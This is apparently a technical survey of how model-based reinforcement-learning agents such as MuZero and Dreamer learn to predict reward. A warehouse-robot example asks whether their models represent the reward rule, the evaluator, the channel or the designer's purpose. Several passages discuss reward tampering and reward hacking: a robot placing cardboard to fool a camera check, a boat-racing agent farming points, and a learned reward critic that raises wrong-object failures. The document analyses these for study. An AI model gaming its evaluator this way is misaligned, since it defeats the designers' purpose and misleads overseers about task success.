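# Reward prediction in model-based reinforcement learning and the representation of the process that generates reward

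## Reward, value and the process that produces reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. Over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, including rewards, and uses those predictions to plan. Somebody chose the rule for giving reward, a person or device applies it, and a wire or file carries the result to the agent. A model that predicts reward may include a lot of information about this process or none. Researchers want to know when including it improves the predictions, and how an agent behaves once its model includes it.

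### States, actions and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that returns one number for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading dock to a shelf. The state consists of the positions of the robot and the parcels and the battery's charge. The actions are to drive, turn, and open or close the gripper. The reward is +1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a better policy. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the state must include everything from the past that still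 matters. Real robots usually observe only part of the state, through camera images and wheel readings. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a good policy for such partially observable problems may need the whole history of observations.

Reward measures a single step. Value measures how much reward lies ahead from a state $s$ if the agent follows a policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

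Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of +1 ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the value of the present state, and one five steps from now adds about 0.59. A robot halfway down the aisle is therefore in a more valuable state than a robot at the dock, though both receive a reward of 0 at that moment.

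A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. After enough trips it may assign a high value to turning left at the end of the aisle with a parcel in the gripper, but it does not predict what the robot would see after the turn. A model-based agent learns how states follow one another and what reward each action brings. It then uses this model to compute a policy, either by dynamic programming (working values backwards from later states to earlier ones) or by searching ahead. This approach is attractive mainly because it can require fewer trials. Murphy notes that model-free methods can need a great many, and trials on a physical machine are expensive.

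A planner is an agent that uses a model to compare courses of action before acting. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model to select the next action, from background planning, which uses it to improve the policy. Many systems do both. MuZero, the game-playing program described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is a planner that learns its own model. In such a model, the reward predictor outputs the expected reward of a step, and the value predictor outputs the expected discounted sum of future rewards.

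### From purpose to number

The formula for value takes the reward $r_t$ as given, but Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the task designer has to craft it as a proxy for what the designer wants, whereas states, actions and transitions come with the environment.

The warehouse's owner wants orders to reach customers, and for that the packers have to find intact parcels on the shelf. This is the designer's purpose. The engineers turn it into a reward rule that gives +1 when the robot has put a parcel on the shelf and 0 otherwise. To check whether that has happened, they mount a camera over the shelf and write a program that looks for a new brown patch of about the right size in the picture. The camera and program together form the evaluator. When the program finds a patch, it sends a message over the warehouse network to a server,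 the server writes +1 to a log, and the training software reads the log. The network, server and log are the reward channel. Only the recorded number enters the agent's training as reward. The rule, the evaluator and the channel make up the reward process, which does not include the designer's purpose.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward process" in much the same way, to mean the implemented reward function and the machinery that collects its sensory input, sometimes along with a way for users to update the function. It also distinguishes intended rewards, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives.

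Real laboratories build evaluators like the brown patch. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025), a robot arm learned to hang a roll of tape on a rack, and the success test was the colour of one hand-picked pixel above the hook. The researchers verified that the test's error was near zero. That is good engineering for the behaviour they checked, but the test could still be wrong if a robot later held something else in front of that pixel. *PAKT* (2026) used trained image classifiers for four assembly tasks and gave a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score passed 0.85, so a perfectly inserted part that scored 0.84 would earn nothing.

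Sometimes the evaluator that produces reward is itself trained on human judgements. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people steered the robot through the task by hand and pressed a button when it succeeded, and a classifier learned from the labelled images. For some tasks, the researchers added examples of false positives and false negatives to make the classifier more accurate. The robot later received its reward from this classifier.

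Evaluators also differ in how much of their input the agent shares. The success detectors in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) use the robot's own observations, so the robot's model in principle has access to whatever determines the reward. One detector requires a ball to stay near the centre for ten consecutive frames, so a single image is not enough to determine the reward. The warehouse camera, by contrast, records the shelf from an angle the robot never has.

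Each link can fail separately. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, list evaluation programs with bugs, supervisors whom somebody deceives, and channels that an agent hijacks. They retell a case in which the weak link was the rule: an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, for a high score, while losing every race. No sensor or wire had to fail for this to happen. Their formalism covers all such cases with one "corruption function" $C_s$, which turns the true reward in a state $s$ into the observed one:

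$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

If a short circuit in the shower gives a household robot full reward regardless of what it has done, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1 in that state. A single function is convenient for proving theorems but too coarse for studying what a model has learned, because it does not separate the effects of a bad reward rule, a dirty lens and a broken cable.

The gap between what an evaluator rewards and the intended task can widen as a robot improves. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy for a drawer task initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and failed in 14.1% because of errors involving the wrong object. Five training runs used rewards from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's behaviour from visual input, and both rates rose in all five. Five other runs used the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. In these, success rose at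 least as much, but wrong-object failures did not change. Both sets of runs used the same task, layout and optimiser, so the difference comes from the reward.

### Four things a model could represent

Textbooks place the computation of reward outside the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task. The reward process is therefore part of the environment, and a model can capture it well, badly or not at all. The claim that a model represents why reward is assigned could mean any of four things.

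The weakest reading is that the model has features that correlate with reward. In the warehouse, a reward of +1 nearly always follows when the gripper opens in front of the shelf. If the gripper left a parcel behind every time it opened in the training data, a model can predict reward almost perfectly from the gripper's state and position, without representing a parcel resting on a shelf.

A model could instead represent the rule that a parcel on the shelf earns +1. Such a model predicts the correct reward for a dropped parcel, but it may not include the camera. The data contain no evidence of the camera as long as the program applies the rule without error.

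A model might also represent the evaluator and the channel, including the brown patch, the size test and the server that loses messages when the network fails. It would predict the log in detail but contain nothing about packers or customers. A model would need to represent the purpose to recognize that a crushed parcel on the shelf is worthless, whatever the log shows.

Five deliveries show how these readings differ. Each column on the right gives the reward that a model would predict from one piece of information alone.

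| What the robot does | Recorded reward | Correlates | Rule | Evaluator and channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the gripper at the shelf, but the parcel falls to the floor | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts a white parcel on the shelf | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Leaves a sheet of brown cardboard on the shelf | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Puts a crushed brown parcel on the shelf | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
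| Puts a brown parcel on the shelf while the network is down | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Only the evaluator and channel match the record in every row, and a model of the purpose predicts the log less accurately than a model of the rule. A model also need not learn the columns in order. It could learn the brown-patch test without learning the rule that the test was meant to apply, and a model with broad information about warehouses could represent the purpose fairly well without representing the camera at all.

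### Predictive advantage

Whether any of this is worth representing, from the standpoint of prediction, depends on how much it lowers the model's errors. Machine learning measures error with a loss, a number that is small when predictions are good. The predictive advantage of representing something further is the fall in that loss:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

Both terms refer to the same episodes, and each is the lowest loss on reward or value that a model could reach with the information it has.

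Log loss is a natural choice for a reward that is either 0 or 1. If the model gave probability $p$ to the reward that then appeared in the log, its loss on that step is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is zero for a probability of one, one bit for a half, two bits for a quarter, and about ten bits for one in a thousand.

Suppose the robot puts 100 parcels on the shelf, 80 brown and 20 white, and the log shows +1 for the brown ones and 0 for the white ones. A model that takes no account of colour can do no better than to predict +1 with probability 0.8 each time. It pays $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits for a brown parcel and $-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.32$ bits for a white one:

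$$0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits per delivery}$$

A model with the colour test that gives 0.99 to the correct outcome pays about 0.01 bits. The predictive advantage is roughly 0.71 bits per delivery. (Giving the correct outcome a probability of exactly 1 would bring it to the full 0.72.)

The gain of 0.71 bits depends as much on the data as on the model. In a warehouse with only brown parcels, the colour test brings no advantage. The gain also doesn't show that the model represents the camera, since the correlate "white parcels earn nothing" would gain exactly as much. A model of the camera can do better than that correlate only if the episodes include cases where the parcel's colour differs from its colour in the picture, such as when an evening lamp makes white cardboard look brown. Once a model predicts the evaluator and the channel correctly, adding the purpose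 doesn't lower the loss on these episodes. It might help if the engineers noticed the cardboard sheets and rewrote the program.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* also used log loss, under the name cross-entropy, to train its image classifiers. In that case, the loss measured how far an evaluator departed from people's labels. For predictive advantage, it measures how far the agent's own model departs from what the evaluator and channel produce, including their mistakes.

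### Three questions to keep apart

We can calculate from the episodes whether representing the colour test would improve prediction, and in the mixed warehouse it would.

The arithmetic cannot settle whether training produces this representation. The network may be too small, white parcels may be too rare, or the correlate may be so much easier to learn that training stops once the network has learned it. A model may also contain information about the camera that it picked up from other data and that does not improve its reward predictions.

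An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to whether its model represents the process that generates reward. A planner whose model includes the brown-patch test could find, by searching ahead, that a sheet of cardboard earns as much as a parcel and is lighter to carry. Delivering the cardboard would be reward tampering, which means raising the recorded reward by changing the reward process or its inputs instead of doing the intended task. But if the search never considers picking up cardboard, having the test in the model makes no difference to what the robot does. A robot can also learn to deliver cardboard without such a model. If a model-free robot once dropped some on the shelf by accident and received +1, it can acquire the habit by trial and error without predicting how the camera works.

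## How MuZero-style planners learn to predict reward and value

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, mastered chess, shogi and Go by searching ahead with a perfect simulator of the rules. DeepMind designed MuZero to search with a learned model instead. The model learns to predict only what the search uses (rewards, values and good moves) and is not trained to reconstruct images of the board or screen. Researchers can therefore study MuZero to see what a model encodes in its latent state, the vector of numbers it computes its outputs from, when it is trained to make only these predictions.

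### Three functions

The model in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* consists of three neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ compresses the observations so far into a first latent state $s^0$. For Atari games, its input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions, and its output is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ computes a policy and a predicted value from any latent state.

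In the warehouse, $h$ would compress the robot's recent camera images and wheel readings. Given the action "open the gripper", $g$ might return an expected reward of 0.8 and the next latent state, but not a picture of the shelf. DeepMind made $g$ deterministic, so taking the same action from the same latent state always leads to the same next latent state.

### The unroll and the loss

Training starts from a stored stretch of experience. The network $h$ receives the observations up to some time $t$ and nothing later. The training program then applies $g$ repeatedly, using the actions that the agent really took, for $K$ steps. This is the unroll, and DeepMind used $K = 5$. At each step, the program compares the model's predictions with targets from the stored experience:

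$$L_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(p^k, \pi_{t+k}) \right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of the three networks, and the last term discourages large weights. The policy target π is the share of visits that the agent's search gave to each action at that moment. The reward target $u$ is the reward that the agent recorded. (Since only $g$ outputs rewards, the reward errors begin at $k = 1$.)

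The value target $z$ combines $n$ recorded rewards with an estimate of everything after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The last number, ν, is the value that the agent's own search computed when it reached that point. In Atari, $n$ was 10.

This loss receives evidence about reward only through $u$. For the robot, $u$ is the number in the server's log. The loss contains no term for the shelf, the camera program or the network, so a 0 for a white parcel and a 0 for a message lost on the network are identical targets. It also contains no term for the latent states. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) notes that the state reached by unrolling need not match the one that $h$ would compute from the later observations. The paper calls such models value equivalent because they have to match the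 environment's values but not its details.

The reward and value losses differ between board games and Atari. DeepMind used squared error for values in board games. In Atari, it compressed large numbers and then expressed each target as weights on whole numbers from −300 to 300, so that 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. The network outputs a distribution over the same whole numbers and learns by cross-entropy. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020), by one of MuZero's developers, explains that this keeps the size of updates to the network's parameters independent of how large the scores are, which reach 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis. The search uses only the distribution's average.

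### A white parcel, step by step

In the earlier mix of parcels, 80 are brown and earn +1, and 20 are white and earn 0. Under squared error, a model whose latent state carries no information about colour does best by predicting 0.8 for every delivery. Now the robot stands in the aisle with a white parcel, drives to the shelf and opens the gripper. To keep the arithmetic short, let $K = 2$, $n = 2$ and γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent's search estimated values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.62 at delivery and the two steps after it, as the robot heads back for another parcel.

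| Step | Situation | Recorded reward | Predicted reward | Value target | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the aisle with the parcel | – | – | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| 1 | At the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Parcel on the shelf | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The value target at step 0 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.50 ≈ 0.41. The model's prediction is 0.72 higher, which is the false 0.8 discounted by one step.

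Training on each error adjusts the latent states that produced it. $g$ predicted the reward at step 2 from $s^1$, so the error in that prediction passes back to $s^1$, through $g$ again to $s^0$, and finally into $h$, which encodes the pixels of the robot's camera image. The value error at step 1 takes the same path from $s^1$. The value error at step 0 acts directly on $s^0$ and $h$. DeepMind halves the training signal each time it passes back through the start of $g$, so errors from later steps affect earlier states less. No reward or value error reaches $s^2$, and nothing in this unroll trains it to retain the colour of a parcel that the robot has already delivered.

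If the latent state did not distinguish white from brown, the update would also lower the predictions for brown parcels, and the next brown delivery would raise them again. The average squared reward error would stay at 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. It can fall to zero only if $h$ encodes the parcel's colour and $g$ preserves it until the step where the gripper opens. The loss therefore favours a latent state that represents colour, but in these episodes it still does not favour one that represents the camera.

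The reward loss also covers only the steps over which the model is unrolled. If the robot picks up a parcel thirty steps from the shelf, a five-step unroll from that point ends long before the delivery. At that distance, only the value target (and indirectly the policy target) can train the latent state to encode information about how the delivery will be scored.

Unlike the reward target, the value target also contains an estimate made by the agent. If the next parcel at the dock is white too, the search value of 0.50 is too high, and the error stays in the target until later records correct it.

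A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old experience with the latest network, and 80% of its training updates use the fresh policy targets. Schrittwieser explains that it refreshes the policy and value targets but has to leave the stored observations, actions and rewards as they are. If the reward came from a camera program that missed a parcel and recorded a 0, reanalysis would not change that 0.

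Farquhar and colleagues trained the model and the value predictor to be consistent with each other on imagined sequences. Predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere would satisfy this objective, so they also kept the ordinary loss on real experience. In small random decision problems, a version of the consistency training that adjusted the reward predictor to fit the values harmed learning, while a version that left the reward predictor unchanged made learning faster.

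### How the search uses predicted reward

MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root is $s^0$, each branch is an action, and each node is a latent state that $g$ has computed. The program starts at the root and repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + C(m)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad C(m) = c_1 + \log\frac{m+c_2+1}{c_2}$$

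$Q$ is the average value found so far below that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the policy's probability for the action, $N$ is the number of visits to that action, and $m$ is the number of visits to all actions at the node. With DeepMind's constants, $C(m)$ is about 1.25 in a small search. After 49 visits to a node, an untried action with $P = 0.2$ gets a bonus of 0.2 × 7 × 1.25 = 1.75. If 24 of the 49 visits had gone to that action, its bonus would be only 0.07, and whether the search selected it again would depend mostly on $Q$.

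When the program reaches the edge of the tree, it applies $g$ and $f$ once to add a node. It then adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the predicted value at the end, and includes the total in the average $Q$ of every action on the way. From the root, a path of $l$ steps gives:

$$G^0 = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

These are all predictions. The search never consults the log.

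For the robot with the white parcel, driving to the shelf and opening the gripper is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.50 ≈ 1.13 under the model that has no information about colour. The robot could also put the white parcel down and deliver a brown one, with the reward coming on the sixth action. Under the same model, that plan is worth 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.50 ≈ 0.74, so the robot delivers the white parcel. Once the model includes colour, the white delivery is worth 0.41 and the brown one about 0.86. If the search reaches the second plan, the robot leaves the white parcel behind and a customer is still waiting for it, even though the reward predictions have improved.

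DeepMind ran 800 such simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Longer searches kept helping in Go, where MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect simulator. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations, and DeepMind suggests that the learned model was less accurate there.

### When reward comes only at the end

In chess, shogi and Go, the only reward is −1, 0 or +1 at the end of the game. For these games, DeepMind left out MuZero's reward loss, so it trained no reward predictor. DeepMind also used no discount and gave every position the final result as its value target. MuZero's success at board games is therefore evidence about value prediction.

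A warehouse could work in the same way if the server recorded only a total at the end of each shift. The value predictor would then have to represent all the information about how deliveries score. The only evidence that white parcels earn nothing would be lower totals on shifts with many of them, which is much weaker than a 0 straight after a delivery.

### Adding other targets

A single number per step gives a network little to learn from, especially when the number is usually 0. Researchers have therefore added training targets, which change what information the latent state contains.

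*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learned from about two hours of play per game. One addition is a consistency loss. After each unrolled step, the training program applies $h$ to the image that actually came next and trains the model to bring its predicted latent state closer to the result. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step.

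Averaged over 26 games, EfficientZero scored 194% of human performance with the consistency loss and 88% without it. To see what the latent states contained, Ye and colleagues froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to turn latent states back into images. The decoder reconstructed the current screen well with or without the consistency loss, so $h$ had preserved much of the image even though it was not trained to do so. But when $g$ had predicted the states several steps ahead, the decoder could recover the basic image only if the network had been trained with the consistency loss. In the warehouse, the present latent state might well include a visible camera that has no effect on any reward prediction, and $g$ might lose that information after a step or two.

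EfficientZero also changes the reward target. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict on exactly which frame the point will be lost. Ye and colleagues therefore replaced the reward of each step with the discounted sum of rewards up to that step, which they call the value prefix:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

A recurrent network predicts this sum from the whole sequence of unrolled latent states. On a fixed set of Pong data, predicting single rewards gave lower error on the training examples, but predicting the sum gave much lower error on held-out examples after five unrolled steps. Without the value prefix, the average score fell from 194% to 148%. If the warehouse network delayed some messages by a step or two, a model of the sum could predict that a delivery will soon be rewarded without predicting the exact delay,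 so training would put much less pressure on it to represent that part of the reward channel.

When training on old experience, EfficientZero also uses fewer recorded rewards in the value target and estimates the rest of the target with a fresh search. The target then reflects the agent's current behaviour more closely, but it depends more on predicted reward.

### Reconstructing what the agent observes

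Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by imagining the future, adds a much stronger demand. In its third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the model's prediction loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

The latent state consists of $z_t$, which encodes the current input, and $h_t$, a running memory (not MuZero's function $h$). From these, the model is trained to reconstruct the observation $x_t$ and to predict the recorded reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. Two further losses make each latent state predictable from the one before. The reward target is the same as MuZero's, but the training loss also includes a term for reconstructing the observation.

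Suppose the robot can see the shelf camera, which cleaners sometimes knock so that it points at the wall. MuZero's loss trains the latent state to include the camera's direction only if that improves predictions of reward, value or policy. Dreamer's reconstruction term favours including it regardless, because the robot's image changes when the camera moves. *MuDreamer* (2024) states that reconstruction requires all information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. That is a little too strong, because if the camera never moved, the decoder could learn to draw it in the same place every time without using the hidden state. A detail that covers only a few pixels also adds little to the reconstruction loss. Reconstruction will not encode the program on the server, because the robot cannot see it.

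If the latent state includes the camera's direction, the reward predictor can learn its connection to reward with fewer failed deliveries than a network that has to discover the camera from reward errors alone, though the predictor may not use the information.

Dreamer is a background planner. It trains a policy on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps instead of searching before it acts. It scores these sequences with predicted rewards and an estimated value for what follows. Its value network also trains on recorded rewards, with a lower weight, to help where rewards are hard to predict.

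Hafner and colleagues tested agents on 14 tasks, preventing either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction errors from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. In such an agent, reward has little influence on what the model represents, and the model could come to represent the evaluator without any contribution from reward prediction.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

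MuZero and DreamerV3 are now reference designs, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses MuZero to explain planning in latent space. MuZero's original loss, which has no target for the latent state, now appears mostly in theoretical work. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies it in linear systems with random noise, where proofs are possible.

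Recent tree-search planners keep the recorded reward as the target but add a loss on the next latent state. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains UniZero, a transformer-based planner, with losses for the next latent state, reward, policy and value. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) extends a successor of EfficientZero to many humanoid-control tasks at once. Its model receives a code for the current task when it predicts reward, so it doesn't have to infer that part of what determines the reward. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divide the latent state into parts that are meant to correspond to objects. If the robot can see a shelf camera, the camera might get its own part. For continuous movements, *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) combines a consistency loss with reward and value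 losses on every latent state of the unroll.

Dreamer's successors differ in whether they use reconstruction. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps it, along with the reward loss. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder and matches the latent state to a compressed code of the image instead, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts the next such code. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) compares reconstruction with an objective based on bisimulation, which treats situations as equivalent when they lead to the same rewards and equivalent futures. With the same architecture, reconstruction gave substantially lower average performance, though it made almost no difference on one running task and helped on a walking task.

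Some systems now learn most of their latent state before training on reward. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), first learns from videos and actions, then gains a reward predictor through finetuning. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), task rewards train a separate predictor during pretraining, but its errors cannot change the world model. Such a predictor can use information about the evaluator only if other objectives have already put that information into the latent state.

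In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text, as both the world model and the policy. They freeze its roughly three billion weights and train small add-on networks, without a decoder to reconstruct the pixels. Predicted latent states must match states that also include the new observation, and these must in turn match the output of a separate, frozen image encoder.

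Li and colleagues train their reward predictor on latent states that the model predicts a varying number of steps ahead, because it will later have to predict rewards for such states. The target is again the reward that the environment returned. As written, their loss trains the reward predictor's own weights, so the latent state's content comes mainly from pretraining and the other losses.

Across five visual environments, the agent succeeded in 38% of tasks on average, compared with 24% for an adapted world-model baseline and 28% for the better of two model-free methods. That model-free method did much better than the agent on navigation, with 73% against 39%. These experiments measure task success, so they don't show what the reward predictor represents. A vision-language model may well contain information about cameras, warehouses and customers before it receives any reward, whereas MuZero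 could not because it started from random weights.

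## What the prediction loss requires a model to represent

A model can often reach the lowest possible loss on MuZero's training targets without fully knowing the reward process, because quite different warehouses can produce the same log.

### Two explanations with the same loss

In warehouse A, the camera program finds every brown parcel, but the network loses one message in ten at random. In warehouse B, the network delivers every message, but the program misses one brown parcel in ten at random. The robot can observe neither the program nor the network. In both warehouses, a brown parcel on the shelf earns +1 with probability 0.9, whatever happened before.

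Let $h$ now stand for the history, meaning everything the robot has observed, done and received so far (not MuZero's representation function), and let $a$ be its next action. A reward process $M$ gives each possible reward $r$ a probability $P_M(r \mid h,a)$, and a model gives it a probability $q(r \mid h,a)$. The model's expected log loss is

$$L_M(q) = \mathbb{E}_{h,a}\left[\sum_r P_M(r \mid h,a)\,\bigl(-\log_2 q(r \mid h,a)\bigr)\right]$$

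The reward process affects this formula by setting the probabilities $P_M$ and by influencing which histories occur, because past rewards are part of the history. Suppose A and B give the same reward probabilities for every history and action, and the rest of the environment is also the same. Then the first reward has the same distribution in both warehouses, and so do the robot's response, the second reward, and so on through the episode. The reward probabilities and the distribution of histories are therefore the same for A and B, so $L_A(q) = L_B(q)$ for every model $q$.

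If the two losses are equal for every model, so are their minimums. A model reaches the minimum by predicting 0.9 for each brown delivery, which gives a loss of about 0.47 bits per delivery. It can do this by representing an unreliable network, an unreliable program, or just the number 0.9. More data of the same kind will not distinguish between these explanations. The same is true with squared error, where the minimum is 0.09 in both warehouses.

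Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this as the defining problem of econometrics, where it is called identification. The problem is whether the data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that produce the same observations. Rawat adds that reinforcement learning researchers usually own the simulator and can create whatever variation they need. A researcher with a simulated warehouse could disconnect the network and see what happens, but the robot has only its log.

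When two explanations of the rewards fit the training data equally well, the penalty on large weights in MuZero's loss favours the one that the network can encode with smaller weights, which may not be the true one.

The condition "for every history and action" is hard to meet. If dust on the lens causes the missed parcels in warehouse B, and the robot can wipe the lens, wiping raises the reward in B but not in A, so data that include some wiping distinguish the two warehouses. Faults that persist also give a model more to represent. If the network fails for an hour at a time, one missing reward makes another likely, and a good model has to keep track of the fault. But a lens that fogs up for an hour at a time would produce the same pattern, so the model still needn't represent which device has failed.

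Training covers only the histories that occurred. If the robot never wiped the lens, A and B have the same training loss, even though their predictions would differ if it did. For the same reason, the distal model, in which reward tracks the parcel on the shelf, can have the same training loss as the proximal model, in which reward tracks the signal that reaches the agent.

### Why the designer's purpose drops out

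The owner's purpose influences which rule the engineers write, which camera they buy and how they connect it. It has no direct effect on the server. Let $G$ be the purpose, and let $M$ be the rule, evaluator and channel together. If the purpose affects reward only through $M$, then

$$P(r \mid h,a,M,G) = P(r \mid h,a,M)$$

Statisticians say that $M$ screens off $G$ from the reward. With log loss, the lowest loss a model can reach is the uncertainty that remains given its information, which is the conditional entropy $H$. The predictive advantage of adding the purpose is therefore

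$$\Delta = H(r \mid h,a,M) - H(r \mid h,a,M,G) = 0$$

For the crushed brown parcel in the earlier table, the brown-patch test already predicts the +1 in the log.

The derivation fails if the purpose affects reward in some other way. An owner who cares about fragile goods might put a soft mat on the shelf, where the robot cannot see it. Knowing what the owner cares about would then help a model predict whether a parcel slides off, even if the model had a perfect description of the rule, camera and network.

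When the model is uncertain about $M$, it has to average over the possibilities:

$$P(r \mid h,a,G) = \sum_M P(r \mid h,a,M)\,P(M \mid h,a,G)$$

The purpose now matters, but only through the last factor, as evidence about which mechanism is in place. Information theory turns this into a limit:

$$I(r;G \mid h,a) \le I(M;G \mid h,a)$$

The left side is the average number of bits by which knowing the purpose improves the prediction of the next reward. The right side is how much information the purpose gives about the mechanism beyond what the history already gives. If the history determines the mechanism, both are zero.

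Suppose the robot works in many warehouses. Half the owners want parcels on the shelf, and the other half want flat cardboard there for packing. Engineers occasionally rewrite the camera program without any sign that the robot can observe, and nine times in ten the new program rewards what the owner wants. When the robot delivers its first sheet of cardboard after a rewrite, a model with no information about the owner can do no better than predict reward at even odds, for an expected loss of 1 bit. A model that includes the owner's purpose has an expected loss of about 0.47 bits, so its predictive advantage is 0.53 bits.

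That first reward shows which program is running, so the purpose doesn't help predict rewards from the second sheet onwards. If the engineers rewrite the program once in every thousand cardboard deliveries, the advantage averages 0.0005 bits per delivery. In the earlier mix of brown and white parcels, the colour test gave an advantage of 0.71 bits per delivery, more than a thousand times as much.

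Representing the purpose helps slightly more with value prediction than with reward prediction, because value depends on rewards that the agent has not yet received. A model may represent today's program exactly and still be uncertain about next week's. An owner who finds cardboard on the parcel shelf will probably ask the engineers for a fix, so representing the purpose can help a model predict the value of delivering cardboard even when it no longer helps predict the next reward. With γ = 0.9, though, a reward fifty steps away has a weight of only 0.005, so the fix has to come soon to affect the value much.

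### What a planner's model may leave out

The equal-loss argument allows a model to ignore differences that never affect the probability of any reward. A planner can ignore more than that, because its search uses only expected rewards and values. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise condition for a model that is good enough for such calculations. It uses the Bellman operator of a policy π:

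$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The operator takes one step from $s$ under the policy, and adds the expected reward to the discounted number at the state $S'$ where the step ends. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

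$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi} v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi} v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

This condition depends only on the expected reward. A server that gives 0.9 for every brown parcel is therefore value equivalent to one that gives +1 with probability 0.9, although log loss easily distinguishes them.

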